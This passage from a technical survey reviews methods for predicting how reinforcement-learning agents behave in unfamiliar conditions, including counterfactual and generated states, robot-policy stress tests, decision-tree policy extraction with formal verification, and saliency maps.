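Wibowo and colleagues also count changes outside this list, in what the agent observes and in how its chosen actions are carried out. A dirty camera lens or a worn motor could make an agent behave strangely in a place it knows well, and exploring with a clean lens and a working motor would not reveal this.

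Shift C depends on a condition that nobody can check by looking at the environment. A missing piece of wall seems trivial to a person, but the network may respond to it unexpectedly. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studied how agents respond to changes this small.

### One filled line

Amidar is a video game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of line segments, scores by filling in each segment for the first time, and dies if they touch one of five enemies. Witty and colleagues built a version with an editable board and trained deep Q-networks, which estimate a Q-value for each action from the screen image and choose the action with the highest value.

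They divide all valid states into three sets. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are those that no sequence of actions leads to from the normal start. To produce off-policy states, they let people or other agents control the player for a while, or took 10 or 20 random actions, before handing control back to the agent. Frost and colleagues later did something similar, but here the purpose was to measure performance, and nobody had to watch. To produce unreachable states, they edited the board before the game began by removing or shifting enemies, adding or filling in segments, or moving the player.

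In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it brought the agent slightly closer to completing the level. Filled segments and new start positions hurt the agent's performance most. In these games, the agent mostly stood still and often died before covering a single segment. The altered games were not much harder in themselves. Agents trained on boards with filled segments scored 77% of what the original agent scored in the normal game, and agents trained with random start positions scored 90%.

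To see why the agent failed, Witty and colleagues compared activity in the network's last layer in altered states with its activity in training states. The agent did worse the further an altered state was from anything in training. In shift C, clips are supposed to help because the internal representation barely changes, but here a change that a person would hardly notice altered it a lot. A developer relying on clips from the unaltered environment should therefore measure this distance first.

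The network also overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states in every experiment. Its errors in on-policy states were small and about as often too low as too high. It could predict a good score for a player that was about to stand still until an enemy arrived. Selecting clips by Q-value is therefore especially unreliable in off-policy and unreachable states.

The new start positions are unreachable even though an exploration policy could walk the player to the same spot on the board, because by then it would have filled in some segments and the enemies would have moved. Clips from reachable states may still help predict behaviour in unreachable ones. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that an agent that has learned to act well in more of the reachable states is less likely to rely on accidental correlations, such as a background colour that goes with a certain action, and so is more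 likely to cope in unreachable states. In the Amidar experiments, an agent that began each training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward on all the edited boards. If counterfactual clips show an agent failing in reachable states, a developer should probably expect trouble in unreachable ones too, but success in the clips is much weaker evidence that the agent will cope there.

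### Generating states that the agent has never reached

Another way to get beyond reachable states is to have a neural network draw them. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded 10,000 frames of an agent at work and trained a generator to reproduce them from a short numerical code. They trained it to be especially accurate in the parts of the image that most affected the agent, and to produce images to which the agent responded as it did to the originals. They then searched for codes x that minimise

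E(x) = T(π(g(x))) + αR(x)

Here g(x) is the image produced from the code, T measures how far the agent's response is from the one the developer wants to find, and R penalises codes unlike those used in training, with α setting the strength of the penalty. If T is the highest Q-value, for example, the search finds states in which the agent's estimated return is low even for its best action. With a different T, a developer can search for states in which the agent would brake hard.

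In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must surface for air, Rupprecht and colleagues searched separately for states in which each action had a high Q-value. When oxygen is low, the only sensible action is to go up, but low-oxygen images also appeared for all the other actions. They concluded that the agent had not learned when to surface. They then found that in ordinary rollouts it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions. They acknowledge that someone could have found the flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but looking at a handful of images was much easier.

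Their other example involves a real change in conditions. They trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians cross only at traffic lights or when no car is coming, then generated 16 states with a low expected return. The images showed other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but never a person about to be hit. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that hitting people is bad. When they moved it to a simulator where pedestrians cross while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

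This correctly predicted a dangerous failure from images alone. But as with critical states, the viewer had to notice that something was missing. It may have been missing because the agent didn't recognise the danger, or because the generator couldn't draw it, having learned from recordings in which pedestrians kept out of the way. Only the test in the other simulator could confirm the failure.

On average, about a quarter of the pixels in each generated state differed clearly from the closest training frame. This is a poor measure of how unfamiliar the states were to the agent, because moving a few enemies around also changes many pixels. To measure how much information the generator loses, Rupprecht and colleagues also had agents play from reconstructed images. Switching from original to reconstructed images left an agent's score at 14 in Pong but lowered it from 64 to 31 in Q*bert. A Q*bert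 agent's response to a generated image is therefore unreliable evidence of what it would do in the game.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that generates images to show what would change an agent's action. Given a state in which the agent chooses one action, the program looks for a minimally different state in which it would choose another. If removing one enemy from the screen changes the agent's choice from "move left and shoot" to "move right", that enemy probably mattered to the decision. One network encodes the image and removes information that reveals the agent's action. Another rebuilds the image from this encoding and a list of action probabilities, which the program can alter to favour a different action.

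They tested the images on 30 people who were not experts in machine learning. The participants compared two agents that played Space Invaders about equally well, one of which could not see its own ship. After watching a full game by each agent, 17 participants (57%) identified the flawed one, but none of them could say what it failed to see. The participants then studied ten counterfactual images for each agent and saw a tally of the objects they had thought each agent paid attention to. After that, 27 (90%) identified the flawed agent and 60% named the flaw. The ship never moved in the images generated for the flawed agent, because its position did not affect what that agent did.

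Another 30 people saw real frames instead of generated ones. For each situation, the program used the agent's own network to find the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently. In this group, 47% identified the flawed agent, compared with 63% of those who saw generated frames, though the difference was not statistically significant. The 25 million recorded frames often contained no close match, so many things differed at once and viewers could not tell which of them mattered.

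An invented image that differs in one respect can therefore be more useful for finding out what an agent relies on than a real one that differs in many. It is less clear that invented images help predict behaviour. Some could never occur, such as a Seaquest image with two submarines for a single player, so the agent's response to them has no bearing on what it will do at test time. The participants also had more help than a developer would get. They knew that one of the two agents had a faulty sensor, and they chose the fault from a list of four. Olson and colleagues decided against asking people to predict actions because earlier research had found this very difficult in such games, with results sometimes worse than random guessing.

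Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) found in *GANterfactual-RL* that many of these images are also inaccurate. When they fed the images back to the agents, those made with the earlier method changed the action as intended in only 17% to 28% of cases. Their own method groups states by the action the agent takes in them, such as moving left or moving right, and trains a network to convert states from one group to another while changing as little as possible. This raised the success rate to between 46% and 70%, depending on the agent. Choosing at random among the five or six actions would do much worse, but a large share of the explanations were still false.

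Huber and colleagues then showed people five important states from each of three Pac-Man agents that had trained with different rewards. Participants had to say which object mattered most to each agent, for a maximum of three points. The 30 people who saw no counterfactual images scored 0.8 on average, the 28 who saw images made with the older method scored 1.18, and the 23 who saw images made with the new method scored 1.65. But the groups did not differ significantly when participants had to choose which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. People can understand what an agent is trying to do and still be wrong about how well it will do it. Many assume that an agent that avoids ghosts will score well because it lives longer, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts when they turn blue.

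### Newer methods and edited scenes

Much of the later research explains why an agent did one thing instead of another. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) selects an important trajectory and shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In the lunar-landing task, every alternative earned less reward than the chosen trajectory. This supports the claim that the agent acted well in familiar conditions, but does not show how it would act in unfamiliar ones. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

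*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) deals with changed environments, but only after the agent has failed. The agent makes coffee in a small virtual world and trained on fixed layouts, so it fails if someone moves, removes or blocks an object. A network that predicts backwards in time then draws what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action. In a study with 70 people, those who saw these pictures identified the cause of the failure significantly more often. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the agent to make its expectations rigid and easy to depict. A policy that tolerates some variation might be harder to explain this way. Developers could still use such pictures before release to learn which features of a scene must not change.

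The most thorough tests of prediction in unfamiliar conditions come from robotics. The robots in question learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the methods need only a policy that turns camera images into actions. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, start with photographs of ordinary scenes and have an image model edit them, for instance to change the lighting or add a person beside the table. They then measure how far each edited image lies from ordinary ones in the policy's internal representation, much as Witty and colleagues did for Amidar. Images beyond a certain threshold count as anomalies, and the predicted success rate is

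R ≈ 1 − α

where α is the share of edited images that count as anomalies. The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gives the known success rate in ordinary scenes.

More than 500 trials on real robots tested the predictions in twelve altered conditions. The predicted success rate was off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. The method also correctly predicted a result that few people would have guessed. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference. With an average error of 0.19, the method can't reliably tell a 70% success rate from a 90% one, but it can show which conditions need testing or more training data. After training on extra data from the three conditions with the lowest predicted success rates, a policy did two to seven times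 as well in them.

A video of a robot's predicted behavior can show how it might fail, which a predicted success rate doesn't. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes a way to generate such videos. The team edited the first image of a scene, and a video model generated what the robot's cameras would see as the policy acted for eight seconds. People judged from the videos whether the policy succeeded. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. Across the whole study, they ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the policy.

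For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the videos correctly predicted that having to handle unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most, a new background less, and extra toys on the table least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86. The videos also showed how the policy failed. In many of its failures with new objects, the robot went for something more familiar, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl. The team also generated scenes with hazards such as sharp knives, found potentially unsafe behaviour, and reproduced examples of it on real robots.

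These videos show a wide range of situations, as generated images do, and also the continuous behaviour that Frost and colleagues wanted people to see. The real trials are some evidence that the generated scenes are realistic enough, although the predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones. A developer could use the videos to decide which conditions to worry about, but would still need real trials to find out whether the robot succeeds often enough to release.

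## Can a neural policy be rewritten as rules that a developer can read and check?

A state-to-action explanation specifies which action the agent takes in which states, such as "right in the top row, down everywhere else" for π_down. With a video, the viewer has to infer the rule from what the agent did in one situation. Researchers have extracted such rules from neural networks that play simple games or control simulated machines. Some sets of rules are short enough to read, and some are simple enough for a computer to prove that they never fail. But the extracted rules usually form a new policy that only resembles the network. A proof about the rules applies to the agent only if the developer releases them in place of the network or can bound the difference between the two.

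### Asking when the agent does something

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers people's questions about a robot's policy, such as "When do you move down?" The system describes states with predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the robot is in the top row". It finds the recorded states in which the robot took the action, lists which predicates are true and false in each, and simplifies these lists into a short logical expression. For π_down, the answer would be "when I am not in the top row" if the recordings covered the whole twelve-cell grid, but "never" if they came only from training.

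Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report two problems with this method in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. The work of simplifying grows in proportion to 3ⁿ/n, where n is the number of predicates, which is about 5,900 for ten predicates and 174 million for twenty. The method also fails when the predicates are too coarse. If an agent sometimes takes an action under every combination of true and false predicates, the simplified answer to when it takes that action is "always", which is useless. This happened in two of the four environments they tried, including the simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

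A developer can know when the agent takes each action without knowing what happens next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) therefore presents a program that summarises a policy as an abstract policy graph. Each node in the graph is a group of similar states, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

1. Sort the recorded states by the action the policy takes in them.
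2. Within each group, measure how strongly each yes-or-no feature affects the state's value, which is the expected return from that state onwards.
3. Take the feature with the strongest effect in any group, and split that group in two by it.
4. Repeat until no feature has an effect above a chosen threshold.
5. Count how often the agent moves from each group to each other group.

The strength of a feature f is the size of

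I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. If half the states have the feature, and the averages are 10 without it and 4 with it, the strength is 6 × 0.5 = 3.

For π_down, all eight lower cells have the same action and the same value, so they form one group, whose only arrow leads back to the group itself. Topin and Veloso suggest looking for such loops. The splits also give an exact condition for membership in each group, at least among the recorded states, so a developer can see which features matter in that group and which the agent ignores.

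The method was tested in a simulated workshop where an agent makes items out of other items. One graph showed that the agent made item 1 exactly when it had items 2 and 3, the required parts. With recordings from 10% of the states, the method correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time. The graphs stayed small, growing more slowly than the number of items even as the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion.

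Predictions of later actions were consistently correct in workshops without chance events. When making an item only sometimes used up its parts, accuracy fell steadily with each further step, because the arrows average over all the states in a group. The policies in these tests came from an exact planning algorithm, so the results don't show how well the graphs describe a neural network that behaves erratically in rare states.

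### Why 99% agreement can be too little

A decision tree is a more compact way to write a whole policy. It is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball more than three units to the left?", and each path through the tests ends in an action. The simplest way to get one from a network is to run the network, record the states it encounters and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to the recordings as a surrogate policy.

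An episode may contain hundreds of decisions, so a tree with 99% fidelity can still disagree with the network at least once in most episodes. If the tree has an independent 1% chance of disagreeing at each step, the chance that it never disagrees in 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A single disagreement may be harmless, but it may also take the tree into a state that the network never visited. Further mistakes are likely there because the tree was not fitted to such states.

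*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal calculation of how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step and T the number of steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case the tree is lost from then on and forfeits one unit of reward in each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain. The expected loss is

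Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (T − t + 1) ≤ min(T, T²ε)

With T = 200, the sum is about 114 of the 200 units at ε = 1%, and still about 19 at ε = 0.1%. The general guarantee for plain imitation is that the extra loss is at most T²ε. For ε = 1% this bound is 400, which guarantees nothing because only 200 units can be lost.

The remedy is to train the tree on the states that it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm called DAgger that does this. It runs the imitator, records what the expert would have done in each state the imitator reached, adds these examples to the data and trains again. If the imitator's error rate on its own states is ε, its extra cost is at most

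uTε

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2, the bound for 200 steps at 1% is 4 instead of 400.

The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. In the start cell of the twelve-cell grid, a mistaken step down lowers the return by 0.2 if π_up then takes over, but by 2.8 if π_down does. If one mistake loses all later reward, as when a pole falls over, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. The tree must also make few errors in the states it reaches, which a small tree may not manage.

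### How VIPER builds a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that adapts DAgger to decision trees and uses the network's Q-values to decide which mistakes matter most.

1. Run the current policy for several episodes. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Record the action that the network would take in every state reached, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
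3. Draw a training sample from all the examples, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a new decision tree to the sample.
5. Repeat. For the game of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes each.
6. Test all the trees and keep the best.

The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

where V(s) is the expected return from following the network's policy. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same quantity that Amir and Amir used to pick clips for HIGHLIGHTS. A state with Q-values of 10, 0 and 1 is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10, 9.8 and 9.9. The tree can then spend its limited number of tests on states where a wrong action is expensive.

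Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why counting disagreements with the original policy is a poor way to judge a surrogate. The original policy walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. Another reward, smaller by less than one unit, is at the right-hand end. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the original at every step but one, but it misses the turning and earns nothing. One that always walks right earns nearly the full reward, despite disagreeing at every step but one. VIPER's measure gives this second surrogate the lower error.

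That choice suits someone who wants to use the surrogate as a controller, but not someone who wants to know what the original agent will do. Anyone who relied on the walker that always goes right would mispredict almost every move the original agent makes. Weighting by Q-values also shares a weakness with the highlight clips. States where the agent fails whatever it does first, such as the bottom-left cell under π_down, get a weight of zero and are never sampled.

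### What Bastani and colleagues proved

They extracted trees for four tasks.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score of tree and network | What they proved about the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 and 21 (perfect) | How far the inputs can shift at five chosen states without changing the action |
| Simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent | 31 | 250 and 250 (perfect) | After a correction, it never misses the ball |
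| Cart-pole, moving right with the pole upright | 3 | 200 and 200 (perfect) | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, under approximate dynamics |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing |

A readable policy made it possible to prove how an agent will behave in simplified Pong. Each branch of the tree fixes the action, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so linear formulas describe the whole system. Bastani and colleagues needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, because the same argument then applies after every return. They gave the formulas to a solver, a program that searches for any starting position that breaks the claim.

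The solver found a failure, although the tree had scored perfectly in testing. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers studied this case, found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top of the tree to override that action. The solver then proved that no failures remained. A slightly longer paddle also solved the problem. Each proof took less than five seconds.

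Proving that the decision tree wins at Atari Pong would require formulas for the game's dynamics, which were not available. The test instead measured how much the inputs would have to change before the tree chose a different action, which took under three seconds per state. For a neural network, the same measurement took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the five states and had not finished after an hour at the fifth.

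The cart-pole work is another reason not to rely on scores. In a version where the cart didn't have to move right, the researchers tried to prove that the tree was stable, meaning that it brings the cart and pole back to rest in the target position. Both the tree and the network had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because a perfect score required only keeping the pole above a certain height. To get a stable tree, they had to extract it from a conventional controller designed for stability.

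### A proof about the tree is not a proof about the network

In simplified Pong, the tree failed from that starting position, but the original network handled it correctly. A developer who planned to release the network would therefore have found a fault that it didn't have. Overlooking a real fault in the network would be more dangerous. After the correction, the tree never misses the ball, but the network still might, and Bastani and colleagues note that they have no way of knowing whether it does.

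A developer who still wants to release the network has to bound how much it differs from the tree. One way would be to prove that both choose the same action in every state in some set. But this requires a proof about the network, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sampling gives a weaker bound. If two deterministic policies choose the same action at every step of an episode, they produce the same trajectory, so whatever holds for the tree in that episode also holds for the network. Suppose the developer runs the network for 1,000 independent episodes and the tree agrees with it at every step. Then, with 95% confidence, the two disagree in fewer than about 0.3% of episodes. This bound applies only to the conditions that produced the 1,000 episodes. In the twelve-cell grid, the tree "right everywhere" would agree with both π_up and π_down over any number of training episodes.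 Even without such a bound, the developer can still use the tree to find suspicious situations in which to test the network.

### Releasing the rules instead

If the developer releases the tree, the explanation is the policy, so its fidelity is perfect and it covers every state. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, INTERPRETER, trains a tree in much the same way as VIPER and then converts it into a short Python program of nested if-else statements, known as a programmatic policy.

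The programs stay short partly because a single test can compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. A tree that tests one number at a time has to approximate this comparison with many separate tests ("if the ball is above 10 and the paddle is below 10", and so on). In the experiments by Kohler and colleagues, such trees scored far below the networks on Atari games.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but they could not match the network in Tennis. In simulated robot control, they did as well as the network with a swimmer and the half-cheetah but failed with a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The performance lost by making a policy readable can therefore range from none to complete failure, and a developer has to measure it for each task.

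Kohler and colleagues also showed that a person can correct these policies by hand. In Seaquest, the submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for picking them up, so the trained agents didn't bring them to the surface. Adding one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, the program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests, because in training it almost always matches the ball's. This shortcut fails when the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. Using the ball's vertical position in that test instead prevented the drop in performance without retraining.

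An edited program is a new policy and may reach states that the old one didn't. Bastani and colleagues reran their proof after changing the Pong tree. A developer who can't prove anything about an edited program should at least repeat the tests.

Whether a program is short enough to read depends on what the developer wants to know. A decision tree with n nodes contains (n + 1)/2 rules, so the 31-node tree for simplified Pong has 16 rules, the Atari Pong tree has 385, and the half-cheetah tree has 4,879. Kohler and colleagues object that nobody can follow VIPER's larger trees in their head. A single decision is still easy to explain, because the Atari Pong trees were at most 16 levels deep, so any action follows from at most 16 tests. But a developer who wants to know whether any of the 385 rules is dangerous needs a computer to search them.

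Studies disagree about whether weighting states by Q-values helps keep decision trees small. Bastani and colleagues found that it reduced the tree needed for a perfect Pong score from 7,967 nodes to 769. Kohler and colleagues found that, also in Pong, trees of equal size performed about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest that the more flexible tests in their trees, inaccurate Q-values or a different way of limiting tree size could explain this.

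Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, shorten rules by letting a rule choose either of two actions that the network rates about equally. In an open grid with the goal in the top-right corner, for example, moving up and moving right are equally good in most cells, and a network may switch between them for no reason. A rule that allows either action can cover a large area. Their program then runs the rules in the environment and refines them if they perform badly. The resulting list describes a good policy, but it doesn't always predict which action the network will take, and two actions that are equally good in training may not be equally good at test time. This matters less if the developer deploys the list instead of the network.

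Almost all of this work also assumes that the policy's inputs are a few meaningful numbers. Bastani's trees and Kohler's programs get the positions of objects, which Kohler and colleagues read from the game's memory. A robot with a camera would need another neural network to find the objects, and a proof about the tree would not cover that network's mistakes. Somebody also has to choose the right numbers. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the inputs for Seaquest leave out the oxygen level, no policy using them can learn to surface when oxygen runs low.

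### Testing an explanation by running it

Terra and colleagues generated explanations in words, then turned them into rules to check them. To produce the text, their program divides each input into levels such as low and high, groups similar states in which the agent took the same action, and keeps the conditions that describe the common ones. A template turns these conditions into sentences. They use a language model only to translate the user's question into a database query, because the models they tried as summarisers left out information and made errors. For an agent that adjusts the tilt of mobile phone antennas, the answer to "When will you uptilt?" began with a condition on five inputs that accounted for 19% of cases, then listed alternatives.

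The same condition often appears under several actions, so when the program converts the text into rules, it gives each condition-action pair a weight. The weight that worked best was the share of times the agent took that action under that condition. The rules then select the action with the highest total weight. A developer can then measure how often the rules agree with the agent and how much reward they earn when they choose the actions in the environment.

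Some states match no condition, either because the program dropped rare cases or because the state never occurred in the recordings. In the moon-landing task, an average of 17% of recorded states matched no condition across the settings tested. For such a state, the program applies the rule whose condition has the nearest midpoint, measured by straight-line distance between the input values.

Using the nearest rule when none applies is sensible for a controller, which has to act in every state. But as an explanation, it makes a confident prediction without the information to support it. If the recordings of π_down contain only the top row, the nearest condition to the bottom-left cell is still "in the top row", so the rules predict that the agent will move right, when it actually moves down. A warning that no rule applies would help a developer more, as would a count of how often this happens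 under test conditions.

Running the rules gave mixed results. In a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the best rules agreed with the agent in about 94% of recorded states and got the car to the top in some episodes. In cart-pole and moon landing, the rules performed badly, which Terra and colleagues attribute to mistakes in a few critical states.

The antenna task shows again that higher agreement with the network does not guarantee better performance. One set of rules agreed with the network on 70% of decisions and earned about 2% less reward than the network. A more detailed set agreed on 80% and earned about 9% less. The simulations were too slow to repeat many times, so the gap may be partly chance, but these results give a developer no reason to expect a better controller from the set with higher agreement.

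### Exact answers about a single decision

Another way to avoid the gap between a surrogate and the network is to query the network directly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes a program that uses exhaustive search to find the robustness region and minimal counterfactuals of a single decision. The robustness region is the connected set of similar states in which the policy takes the same action, and the minimal counterfactuals are the most similar states in which it takes a different one.

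To define similarity, the user describes each state by a list of factors. Some are numbers, such as a row, and others are categories, such as a colour. The distance between two states is

d(s,s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + (number of categories that differ)

where the sum runs over the numerical factors. States at distance 1 are neighbours. The search starts from the chosen state and checks its neighbours. If the policy takes the same action in a neighbour, that state joins the region and the search continues from there. If the action differs, the state is part of the boundary and the search goes no further in that direction.

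In the twelve-cell grid, the factors are row and column. To help a developer understand why π_down moves right in the top-left cell, the search makes six queries. It leaves out the goal because the episode ends there.

| Distance | Cell | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Row 1, column 1 | Right | In the region |
| 1 | Row 1, column 2 | Right | In the region |
| 1 | Row 2, column 1 | Down | Minimal counterfactual |
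| 2 | Row 1, column 3 | Right | In the region |
| 2 | Row 2, column 2 | Down | Boundary |
| 3 | Row 2, column 3 | Down | Boundary |

The agent moves right in three cells, and the smallest change that alters its decision is to place it one row lower. For π_up the region would be the same, but the agent would move up at the boundary. This difference is enough to expose the fault in π_down, although the agent never left the top row in training. The search did not check the bottom row. A second search, starting from row 2, column 1, would find that all eight lower cells form one region where the agent moves down, and the two searches together would cover the whole policy.

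Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to a simulated taxi at three stages of training. The taxi picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination on a grid of 25 cells, a task with 500 states. When the fully trained taxi was at the passenger's location, its decision to pick them up had a region of three states, which differed only in the destination. If the taxi or the passenger was anywhere else, the taxi drove instead. Its decision to drive south from another cell had a region of 125 states. The half-trained taxi wrongly drove north from that cell, and any change to the state altered its decision.

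Whether a region should be large or small therefore depends on the action. Picking up a passenger should depend on exact positions, while a general direction of travel should not. In another gridworld, a trained agent moved forward from one cell, but almost any change in its position or direction made it turn, so the region contained only two states. Elashkin and Grumberg regard this as a sign that the policy was brittle, which the reward curves did not reveal.

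Unlike many generated counterfactual images, these answers have perfect fidelity to the policy, because the program gets every action from it. But the region may contain states that can never occur. Only 404 of the taxi's 500 states are reachable, so a developer has to check whether a worrying counterfactual could arise at test time. The choice of factors also determines which states count as similar. If the factors are raw pixels, the nearest counterfactual might differ from the original state by only a meaningless speck.

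The search time grows with the size of the region, and ten factors with ten values each give ten billion states. For large problems, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes that alter a decision. Unlike the full search, it doesn't show how far the decision holds in other directions.

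## Do highlighted inputs show what an agent relies on?

An agent that plays from screen images receives thousands of pixels rather than a short list of factors that could go into a rule. A saliency map for this kind of agent usually marks the parts of the image that most affect its output with coloured patches. These maps have revealed that some agents relied on a planted cue, which nobody could tell from watching them play. But a map shows only where an agent is sensitive, not how it uses what is there, and researchers have often drawn conclusions that their maps don't support. In Pong, the maps looked sensible even for agents whose play collapsed once the opponent's paddle disappeared from view.

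### Blurring an image patch by patch

A simple way to find out whether an agent uses part of an image is to hide that part and see what changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a method for agents that play Atari games, applying it to each frame.

1. Run the network on the original frame and record its output.
2. Blur a small round patch of the frame, leaving the rest sharp.
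3. Run the network on the altered frame and measure how far the output has moved.
4. Move the patch by five pixels and repeat until the patches cover the frame. The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels, so this takes 256 patches.
5. Colour each part of the frame according to the size of the change.

The method uses a blur because a plain grey square would add edges and colour that the network might react to. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, mostly makes its exact position uncertain.

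The score for a patch is

S = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

where uₐ is the network's raw score for action a in the original frame, and u′ₐ is its raw score in the blurred one. The network turns these raw scores into action probabilities. The agents also estimate their expected return, and the same calculation on that estimate gives a second map.

The formula discards the direction of the change. In the twelve-cell grid, suppose the inputs are the row and the column, and the raw score is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. Changing the row from the first to the second switches π_up from "right" to "up" and π_down from "right" to "down". S is 1 in both cases, so a map would mark the row as equally important to both policies without showing that one climbs back and the other gets stuck.

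S can also be large when behaviour doesn't change. If blurring a patch raised all four raw scores by 1, S would be 2, but the action probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between raw scores.

Other kinds of map alter the input differently or measure a different change.

| Map | What changes in the input | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Each pixel, by a tiny amount | How fast the output changes |
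| Blur | A small patch | The change in the raw scores of all actions |
| Object | A whole object, painted over with the background colour | The fall in the Q-value of the chosen action |
| SARFA | One feature, such as a chess piece | The fall in the chosen action's value relative to the others, reduced if the others also change relative to each other |

Gradient maps are quick to compute, but Greydanus and colleagues found them hard to interpret because the tiny input changes they are based on often don't correspond to anything that could happen in a real image. Some networks have an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the image more weight than others, and these weights form another map.

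Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) because the blur and object methods often highlight things that have nothing to do with the chosen action. In chess, for example, removing a player's queen makes every move worse, so the queen looks important even when it plays no part in the move. SARFA first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

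P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(a′)

It then combines two numbers. Δp is the fall in the chosen action's share when the feature is removed. K is 1 if the other actions keep the same values relative to each other, and approaches 0 the more these change. The saliency of the feature is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

which is low if either number is low. Suppose removing the queen lowers the Q-value of every move by 3. The object method gives the queen a saliency of 3. With SARFA, the shares don't change, so Δp is 0 and the queen's saliency is 0. This makes for a cleaner account of one decision, and the maps helped chess players solve puzzles. But a developer might also want to know that losing the queen would wreck the agent's prospects, which SARFA deliberately leaves out.

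### Agents that read the answer off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether maps could reveal a hidden flaw by building agents that had one. In three Atari games, they added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness showed which action an expert agent was most likely to choose. They trained new agents to copy the expert, which an agent could do by using the hints, without learning much about the game. Control agents were trained in the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to rely on the rest of the frame.

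After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because the agents with useful hints responded strongly to the hint pixels.

A developer needs to find this kind of flaw before release, since the hints might be missing at test time. Neither the score nor a recording revealed it. But the conditions made the flaw unusually easy to find with highlighting. The hint pixels were separate from everything else on the screen and had no legitimate use, so seeing them highlighted was enough to identify the flaw, and the researchers knew where to look.

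To find out whether people without that knowledge would notice, they surveyed 31 students. The students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, first in ordinary videos and then in the same videos with saliency maps.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Ordinary video | With saliency maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
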